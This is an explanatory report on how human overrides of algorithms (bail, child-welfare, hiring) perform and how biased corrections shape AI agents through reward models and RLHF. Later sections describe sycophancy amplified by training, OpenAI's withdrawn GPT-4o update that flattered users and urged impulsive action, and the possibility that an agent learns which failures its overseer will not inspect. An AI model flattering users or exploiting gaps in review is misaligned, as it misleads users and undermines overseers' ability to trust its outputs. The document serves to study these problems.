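where R(j) is the share of defendants the judge released, M(j) is the share of those people who committed misconduct, and A(R(j)) is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that the judge's ranking was worse than the algorithm's.

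Court records show M(j) but not A(R(j)), because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where a human decision determines whether anyone sees the true outcome. Assuming that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well, or that all would have behaved badly, only narrows the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to somewhere between 0% and 98%.

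Defendants arrested at the same time and place went before whichever judge was on shift. This assignment was close to random, so judges saw about the same mix of defendants once the researchers had adjusted for shift and time. For all defendants at or below a given risk score, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if all these defendants had been released.

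Suppose, for example, that judges who release 80% of a group see a misconduct rate of 15.5%, and judges who release 90% see 15.1%. The line then reaches 14.7% at full release. That is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people who were in jail. (The first two figures are invented, but 14.7% is the study's estimate for all defendants.)

Repeating this at other risk scores gave the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. For the roughly 84.5% of defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 17% would have a Δ of 3.2 percentage points. Some judges had few cases, so the researchers corrected for chance before estimating how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

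On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The 70% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90%.

Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If judges had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%. The rate among released defendants would therefore have fallen, but the number who committed misconduct would have increased from about 13 to an estimated 14.7 per 100 defendants.

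Checking overrides one at a time can mislead. The study's averages imply that about 29% of the people released against the tool's advice committed misconduct. The rate among people released on its advice was about 14%. Someone who checked each outcome separately would count 71% of the lenient overrides as correct, but releasing a high-risk defendant while jailing a low-risk one can be a poor choice even if the high-risk defendant will probably behave well.

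The results assume that the straight line is a good guide and that judges were pursuing the aim the law gave them. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often did not have to extend far. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but when misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% did worse than the algorithm. Judges' performance was not just luck, since their results in the first half of the period helped to predict their results in the second.

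### What set the better judges apart

The better judges, loosely defined, were all those with less than a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to facts the algorithm already used, such as whether a defendant was on parole. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges did better, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

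The main difference between the better judges and the rest seems to be how they used information the tool didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from facts the tool also had, then estimated the misconduct that would have resulted if judges had always followed their usual pattern. Both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. Departing from the pattern improved the better judges' results and worsened the other judges' results. Overall, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the tool for the better judges and 3.5 points higher for the rest.

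Judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges had seen. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose reports listed aggravating factors, both of which predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often imposed supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

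Weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic but irrelevant cases. After a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the release rate for unrelated defendants over the next four shifts fell by 5.6 points among weaker judges and barely changed among better ones. Across all judges, the extra detentions mainly affected low-risk defendants, and misconduct among those released did not decline measurably. An agent trained on overrides from those shifts could learn this extra caution, even though the judges soon abandoned it.

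This evidence on what makes a better judge is only suggestive. The better group included few judges, and the researchers did not test whether teaching the others to use the same information would improve their decisions.

### A child-welfare score that was wrong

Reviewers may do better when a tool malfunctions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, when deciding whether to investigate a call. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or more, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline. After the tool launched in August 2016, a fault made it read some inputs as zero, so it showed the wrong score for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated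 the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

Staff overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of all the calls it marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of calls that should have had a higher score, and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have been mandatory whatever score the screen displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

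The recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that staff were right. The results of the investigations offer some evidence that they were. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. But these results exist only for calls that staff chose to investigate. The records had also sometimes changed before the researchers recalculated the scores, for example because a different adult had been identified as the perpetrator. If an investigation caused the change, the new score would partly reflect the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered less than the fault.

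Staff had the advantage of hearing the calls and being able to look up the correct records, even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and people trained since then might rely on it more. The tool displayed a score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might instead have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

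The hotline and bail results can both be right, because reviewers can notice errors and still make decisions worse overall. On small-clinic claims, reviewer B at the hypothetical insurer overrides 80% of the agent's errors but only 30% of its correct decisions, so B notices errors. The agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 of these claims. B misses 20 of them and introduces 270 new ones, for a total of 290. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that staff responded to errors in the score, but did not test whether staff made better decisions overall than they would have by following a correct score.

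### Hiring, retail and forecasting

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could hire against the rating, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was costly for these firms, since half of the workers whose jobs had ended left within 99 days and new hires spent their first weeks in paid training. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, using the test increased average job tenure by about 15%.

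Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with tenure 6% to 7% shorter for each one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate. This could be due to the applicants rather than the manager's judgement, because a manager whose green applicants were unusually weak would have good reason to make exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues controlled for the mix of ratings and looked at applicants whom managers passed over but hired in a later month. If the exceptions were justified, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, greens who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% estimate is imprecise.

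The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. That explanation is less likely because the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. Managers might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that exceptions improved it.

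A retail experiment suggests that the value of an override depends on the product. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that the merchants overrode 71% of the tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Yet overrides increased profits for products whose sales were still growing, and reduced them for mature and declining ones. A newer product has less sales history for a tool to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that buyers could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm allocate them among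 stores.

In demand planning, people override computer forecasts of sales. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that these adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results differed between datasets. Planners may adjust a forecast because the sales team has given them new information, but Fildes and Goodwin note that they also do so out of optimism or because the previous forecast was badly wrong. An earlier study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often went in the wrong direction. This is reviewer bias in the sense used here, and it is unusually easy to detect because, unless a product sells out, its sales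 show how accurate both the original and the adjusted forecasts were.

Overrides can also look good because the decisions they replace are crude. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* found that local salespeople raised profits by about 11% by adjusting a lender's prices for car loans. But it estimated that a central system using data to set the best price could have raised profits by up to another 20%.

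### Doctors' departures from guidelines and alerts

The medical evidence is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who studied guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more. Both studies concern written guidelines rather than specific recommendations from a machine.

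Medication alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a potentially harmful drug, are closer to an AI agent's recommendations. But the share of alerts that doctors override is a poor measure of their judgement. Suppose 90 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant to the patient. A doctor who dismissed all 100 unread would be right about 90 but miss the ten that mattered. In a useful study, researchers would judge whether each alert was relevant and record any harm to the patient, including harm caused when the doctor followed an alert and withheld a drug the patient needed.

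### Why the rates differ

The share of overrides that are valid corrections depends on how often the agent is wrong, as well as on the reviewer. Suppose the agent is wrong in a share p of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share c of its errors and a share f of its correct decisions. If every override of an error fixes it, the share of overrides that are valid corrections is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

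Reviewer A at the hypothetical insurer catches 80% of the agent's errors and overrides 2% of its correct decisions. If A's skill stays the same while the agent improves, the results change as follows.

| Agent's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 claims | Correct decisions overridden per 1,000 claims | Share of overrides that are valid corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
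| 2% | 16 | about 20 | 45% |
| 1% | 8 | about 20 | 29% |

Once the agent's error rate falls below about 2.4%, reviewer A introduces more errors than they fix. Whether A should then stop reviewing depends on how much harm each kind of error does, because wrongly refusing a claim may be far worse than wrongly paying one.

Research on courts is consistent with this. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's bail tool with a more accurate machine-learning model, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), however, describes a randomised trial in which the recommendations of a bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, had a higher misclassification rate than judges working alone. Judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly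 from those of judges who did not receive them.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) works out mathematically when a human limit on an algorithm's output helps. In its example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, and the station manager caps it at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the algorithm keeps improving with more data but the manager's rule does not, the cap eventually adds little or nothing. The cap can still help if the algorithm lacks knowledge of the market, uses the wrong model of demand or has corrupted data, a problem similar to the Allegheny fault.

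Private information helps only if the reviewer uses it well, as the bail judges show. At the online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm recommended boxes for orders without considering that some items fold or compress. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study in which warehouse workers who knew this packed some orders in smaller boxes. The researchers suspected that workers also sometimes overrode the algorithm and chose larger boxes to save themselves effort.

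Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In the bail study, a defendant's new arrest usually went to a different judge from the one who had released them, and the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in laboratory studies, people predicted reoffending considerably better when they were told after each case whether they had been right. Feedback can also be one-sided. In a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, decision-makers learn whether the machine was right only if they act, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a rational doctor may then never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

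The share of overrides that correct a real error also depends on which cases reviewers see. The bail judges had to decide every case that came before them, but a company may send reviewers only the cases its agent finds difficult. If the agent were wrong on 30% of those cases and reviewer A remained just as accurate, 94% of A's overrides would be valid corrections. We could infer little from that figure about how A would do on routine claims. A is also likely to make more mistakes on difficult claims, so 94% may be too high.

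### From risk scores to AI agents

Most of the algorithms in these studies were simple scores or forecasts, so the rates do not carry over directly to current AI agents. The bail tool, for example, added up points for facts such as age and prior convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in criminal justice use older statistical methods, and they could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

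When an agent can read the whole case file, its reviewer has less information that the agent lacks, so valid corrections should be rarer. But some of an agent's errors are easier to check than a prediction about the future. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people can be expected to notice when software labels a picture of a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which defendants will appear in court. Similarly, a claims handler with the policy open can see that an agent's letter cites a clause that doesn't exist. Deciding whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud is more like the bail judges' task.

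An override can also do harm by interrupting an agent's plan partway through a task with many steps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who sometimes follows an algorithm's plan and otherwise returns to their usual practice. They prove that even rare departures from the plan can produce much worse results than following either the plan or the usual practice throughout. For example, a reviewer might tell an agent that is moving customer records to a new database to go back to using the old one. Either database would work, but switching halfway could leave each with only some of the records.

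Recchia and colleagues' experiment on checking GPT-4's answers is closer to reviewing a modern agent, although it used separate questions instead of long tasks. Among participants who weren't shown GPT-4's suggested research questions, just under half of overrides were valid corrections. Experts might do better, but if the AI made fewer errors and reviewers became no more accurate, an even smaller share of overrides would be valid.

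## What does a system learn from biased corrections?

A log with many mistaken overrides can still train a good agent if the mistakes are a minority and aren't systematic. If reviewers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of case, the agent learns their bias, and common training methods can make it stronger than it was in the reviewers. Researchers have worked out the theory in detail for one bias, the preference for answers that agree with the person asking. There is much less evidence from deployed systems.

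### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose careful reviewers would choose the better of two letters 70% of the time. If they click the wrong button on one comparison in five, the better letter wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The misclicks shrink this gap from 0.85 to 0.49, but the better letter still scores higher, as it would at any misclick rate below one in two. With 100 comparisons, chance could move the observed 62% by ten points, but with 10,000 it would rarely move it by more than one, so more labels make it more likely that the better letter scores higher.

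A consistent error does not wash out in this way, as the example of rested and strained raters showed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the average preference as

p + fδ

where p is the chance that the better letter wins without the bias, f is the share of labels that the bias affects, and δ is how far it moves the chance in those labels. The formula suits any bias, and the number of labels does not appear in it.

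When raters share working conditions, the loss of information can be large. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes that bias harder to measure. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI outputs.

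Random errors still do harm when data are limited. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model, or 33% for a larger one. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

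Wu then used the damaged models to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate answers, a method called best-of-N. The benefit shrank as the share of swapped labels grew and vanished at 50%. The damaged models' own scores still kept rising with the number of candidates. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment could not detect any bias already in those labels.

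The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons, almost no useful signal remained, but swapping the clearest 30% left the signal largely intact. This is a problem for human review because prejudice can most easily sway a reviewer on close calls, such as an ambiguous invoice.

### Errors of scale and errors of order

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared random and systematic errors in simulated human ratings. A language model played 14 characters, from a child to a chief executive, and rated answers on a scale of 0 to 10. A second, much smaller model learned to predict these ratings from the scores of ten AI judges, each of which assessed one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. On clean data, its predictions accounted for about 58% of the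 variation in the ratings (an R² of 0.58).

The researchers then replaced a growing share of the characters with flawed versions. One kind added random variation of about three points to each rating. Another rated everything up to two points too high or too low, and a third squeezed all ratings into the range from 2 to 8 to avoid extremes. With random errors in 30% of the characters, R² stayed above 0.50. As the theory predicts, the systematic shifts, especially the squeezed scale, did more harm even though they were smaller than the random errors. R² fell below 0.40 when half of the characters had these systematic flaws.

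R² penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall, even if they rank the answers correctly. A strict rater who takes two points off every answer still ranks them correctly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows that such a shift can have little effect. It trained reward models on comparisons with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and the models learned the cut-off points between grades during training. Because these cut-off points moved to compensate, shifting the labels by one grade left performance on a standard benchmark almost unchanged, even when every label was altered (0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean data).

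A reviewer who is equally harsh on every case may therefore do little harm, if the training method can adjust for the harshness. Reviewer B at the hypothetical insurer, however, is harsh only on small-clinic claims, which changes the ranking of the decisions as well as their scores. No single adjustment to all of B's scores would correct those for small-clinic claims without distorting the rest.

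### From a preference to a reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the fullest mathematical account of what a system learns from biased corrections. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an agent on a reward model's scores. *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a user's false belief. For example, if a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does, a sycophantic answer agrees, while a corrective one explains that it doesn't.

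To measure the bias in people's preferences, Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing answers reveals nothing about agreement itself. If P is the chance that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer in a given mixed pair, the *mixed-pair bias statistic* for the question is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

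If reviewers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and labels are unlimited, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrective ones, taken over the answers the agent would give before training. A positive B means that the reward model rewards agreement.

B, the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, can be negative even when that answer wins most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous there. It wins 54% of the time overall. The log-odds are 0.405 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so B is about −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction. Counting how often reviewers side with the user could therefore give the wrong sign for B.

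People's real choices may not fit any set of scores. For example, they might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In that case the result still holds if B is large compared with the reward model's error, but a small positive B does not guarantee it. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the learned reward still favours correction.

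Reviewers who reward answers that agree with the user will do so for users on both sides of a political argument. A reward model can therefore learn to favour agreement even from a dataset that represents the two sides equally.

### How training enlarges a tilt

The agent next trains to earn high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. The *optimisation strength*, β, sets how strongly training favours high scores. In the ideal case, the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score).

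The covariance theorem follows from this formula. For any feature of an output, training changes how often the feature appears by

Cov(feature, exp(β × score)) / Z

where the covariance and Z, the average of exp(β × score), both refer to the agent's outputs before training. The feature becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in outputs with a high exponential score. When β is small, the change is roughly β times the covariance between the feature and the score itself. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to sycophancy, but the feature could equally be a refusal to pay a small clinic.

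For a feature that an output either has or lacks, the change becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's original share of outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × score) for outputs with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at an even split and close to zero when the agent nearly always behaves one way. An agent that is already confident of the facts therefore gives a biased reward less to work with.

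Suppose an agent produces two types of output equally often, and reviewers prefer type 1 in 60% of comparisons between them. The log-odds of that preference are log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If the reward is constant within each type, every type 1 output scores 0.405 more than every type 2 output. At an optimisation strength of 5, training multiplies the odds of type 1 by exp(5 × 0.405), or about 7.6, which raises type 1 from 50% of outputs to about 88%. The table shows results for other strengths and for a weaker preference.

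| Optimisation strength | Type 1 outputs if reviewers prefer them 55% of the time | Type 1 outputs if reviewers prefer them 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% |

An agent that starts from an even split matches the reviewers' rate at a strength of 1 and exaggerates their preference at higher strengths. The result also depends on the starting split. If type 1 made up only 1% of outputs, a strength of 5 and a 60% preference for type 1 would raise its share to about 7%, which is a sevenfold increase but only about 6 percentage points.

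The insurer's override log gives a more extreme result. Suppose that all 2,000 small-clinic claims deserve payment, so the agent's errors are wrongful refusals and the reviewers' mistaken overrides turn payments into refusals. Of the 448 preference pairs in the log, 160 favour payment and 288 (64%) favour refusal. If the reward model used only the clinic's size and the decision, an agent that wrongly refused 10% of these claims before training would refuse about 68% after training at a strength of 5. The two reviewers together refused only 16% of the claims.

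The distortion arises largely because preference training on edits leaves out approvals. If the developer also counted each approval as a preference for the approved decision over its opposite, payment would win 84% of comparisons and training would push the agent towards paying. Reviewer B's bias would still be in the data, but the correct decisions would outweigh it.

Real rewards vary among answers of the same type, and a few extreme scores can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrective answers score 0 and the other 5% score 10. The average corrective answer scores 0.5, so weak training favours agreement. If the two types start out equally common, training at a strength of 0.1 raises agreement to only 50.4%. At a strength of 1, the few high-scoring corrections dominate, and agreement falls below 1%. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers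 score extremely well. A test under weak training may therefore not predict the result under strong training.

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without changing the agent's weights. Shapira and colleagues prove that it increases any feature that is more common among the highest-ranked outputs. Only the ranking matters, so the size of the bias may make no difference. Suppose all outputs of a type get the same reward and the agent picks the best of four candidates. It will choose type 1 unless all four are type 2. If it generates both types equally often, 94% of its choices will be type 1, whether reviewers prefer that type 60% of the time or 51%.

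### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured the tilt in three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some, the user suggests an answer but says they aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer by asking, "Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate.

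On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This was slightly more common with challenges than with suggested answers, and the share was similar in all three reward models. Correcting answers scored higher on the other 60–70%, so a developer who looked only at the average across all questions could miss the many questions on which training would encourage agreement instead of correction.

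The measurement has weaknesses. Telling a model to support the user changes its tone as well as its verdict, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reward for encouraging language. Some questions also did not clearly contain an error. One was about the assistant's favourite colour, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. Larger commercial reward models could also behave differently.

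The researchers tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour by dividing the questions according to whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then applying best-of-N to another model's answers. Choosing from more candidates made sycophantic answers more common where the reward favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

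This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the step from reviewers to reward, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure the preferences of the people whose labels trained the reward models. For that step, they rely on their theory and on a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

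Reward models' preferences may also differ from those of the people they learn from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied superficial features of answers, one at a time, and compared reward models' choices with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The study suggests that ordinary training turns slight patterns in the data into much stronger ones. If so, some of the exaggeration happens before optimisation begins, and assuming a perfectly fitted reward model leaves this out.

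### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. They look for the agent closest to the one that ordinary training would produce, on condition that it agrees with false beliefs no more often than it did before training. They prove that exactly one such agent exists, and that a developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. For a given question, the penalty is

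λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the exponential averages for agreeing and corrective answers. The penalty is zero if training would not increase agreement anyway. In the example with a 60% preference and a strength of 5, it comes to 0.405, exactly the advantage that type 1 had gained from the reviewers' bias. Type 1 then stays at 50% of outputs.

The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy, but doesn't remove whatever sycophancy the agent had at the start. A separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single one that holds agreement steady on average. Sycophancy could still get worse on some questions while improving on others.

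They did not train an agent with their penalty. In the nearest test, the earlier paper *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted points for them. This reduced sycophancy in several open models. Reducing a behaviour by penalising it directly is the easier part, though. The claim that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one still needs testing.

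Both methods need a reliable detector of agreement, and an agent under training may find answers that please the user without triggering the detector. For example, selective framing can support a false belief without stating it. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. An answer key is enough for factual questions, but the insurer would need to know which refusals of small-clinic claims were wrong, because penalizing all of them would also discourage justified refusals.

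### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found the updated model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

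OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later account said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

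This episode fits the theory well but doesn't isolate the cause. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and neither account reports how the same update would have behaved without the thumbs ratings. Memory may also have contributed in some cases. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so user feedback can still be useful. At most, the episode supports the claim that feedback that helps in one mixture of rewards can do harm when it is given more weight.

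Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who rates the answer also wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent people. A user with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that matches it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. The researchers have not tested this conjecture, and ChatGPT's ratings do not test it either. The same concern applies to a professional who instructs an agent and then reviews its work.

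The episode provides clearer evidence about testing. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI normally judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A bias towards agreeable answers can improve all of these, so the trial was unlikely to catch a fault that the same kind of feedback had helped to create. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

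A slower drift might not provoke complaints within days. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on tired people's approvals could make outputs harder to review. They propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue, a new method that they have not tested. They also raise the possibility that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect.

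### Loops that need no retraining

Biased overrides can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody updates its weights. A manager who reads the override log may rewrite the agent's instructions or decide which cases need more review. Those changes alter the next batch of overrides, and the manager may treat the new batch as independent confirmation of the old one.

At the hypothetical insurer, reviewers A and B together overrode 22.4% of small-clinic claims and 9.8% of other claims, although the agent was wrong on 10% of each. If the company now sends every small-clinic claim to a reviewer but only one in ten of the others, 2,000 claims of each kind will produce about 448 logged overrides for small clinics and 20 for the others. Small clinics' share of all overrides rises from 70% to 96%, even though neither the agent nor the reviewers have changed.

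Anyone who counts overrides without dividing by the number of reviewed claims will conclude that almost all of the agent's problems involve small clinics. The company will also learn less about other claims. If the agent's error rate on them rose from 10% to 15%, reviewers would record only about eight more overrides among the 200 they saw, which is easy to mistake for chance. If a promotion rule then let the agent decide other claims alone, there would be no more overrides to reveal its errors on them.

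Now suppose the manager adds a note telling the agent to treat small clinics' invoices with caution. Assume again that all the small-clinic claims deserve payment, and that in every 1,000 of them, the note causes the agent to refuse 90 that it used to pay. For simplicity, assume B would have refused those 90 anyway. The agent's true error rate on these claims rises from 10% to 19%.

| Small-clinic claims | Before the note | After the note |
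|---|---|---|
| Agent's true error rate | 10% | 19% |
| A's override rate | 9.8% | 16.8% |
| B's override rate | 35% | 26% |
| Override rate for A and B together | 22.4% | 21.4% |

B overrides the agent less often because the agent now makes many of the refusals that B used to make. A overrides it more often because A catches most of the new errors. The two changes nearly cancel out, so the combined override rate falls slightly. The note therefore appears to have helped a little, although it has almost doubled the agent's errors.

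The note has also made the original suspicion partly true. The agent was no worse on small-clinic claims than on others before the note was added, but now it is, and about 90% of A's overrides on these claims are valid corrections. A manager who audits A's work will find a careful reviewer correcting mistakes, which looks like a good reason to keep the extra checks and perhaps strengthen the note. To find the cause, the company would have to compare the agent's decisions on the same claims with and without the note, and judge both sets of decisions against something other than B's approval.

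## Can the override record alone tell bias from error?

The earlier calculations for the hypothetical insurer used an assumed true error rate for the agent. A real company would not know that rate, and its override log could fit two opposite explanations equally well.

### Two explanations for one log

Reviewers A and B each reviewed 1,000 small-clinic claims. A overrode the agent 98 times and B 350 times. The explanation so far is that the agent was wrong on 10% of these claims and B overrode many correct decisions. Suppose instead that the agent is wrong on 35% of them, perhaps because it misreads the layout of small clinics' invoices. B, who used to work at such a clinic, catches every error and never overrides a correct decision. A catches 98 of the 350 errors and approves the other 252.

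| Per 1,000 small-clinic claims | If B is biased | If the agent is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 100 | 350 |
| A's overrides | 98 (80 valid) | 98 (all valid) |
| B's overrides | 350 (80 valid) | 350 (all valid) |
| Errors A approves | 20 | 252 |
| Errors B approves | 20 | 0 |

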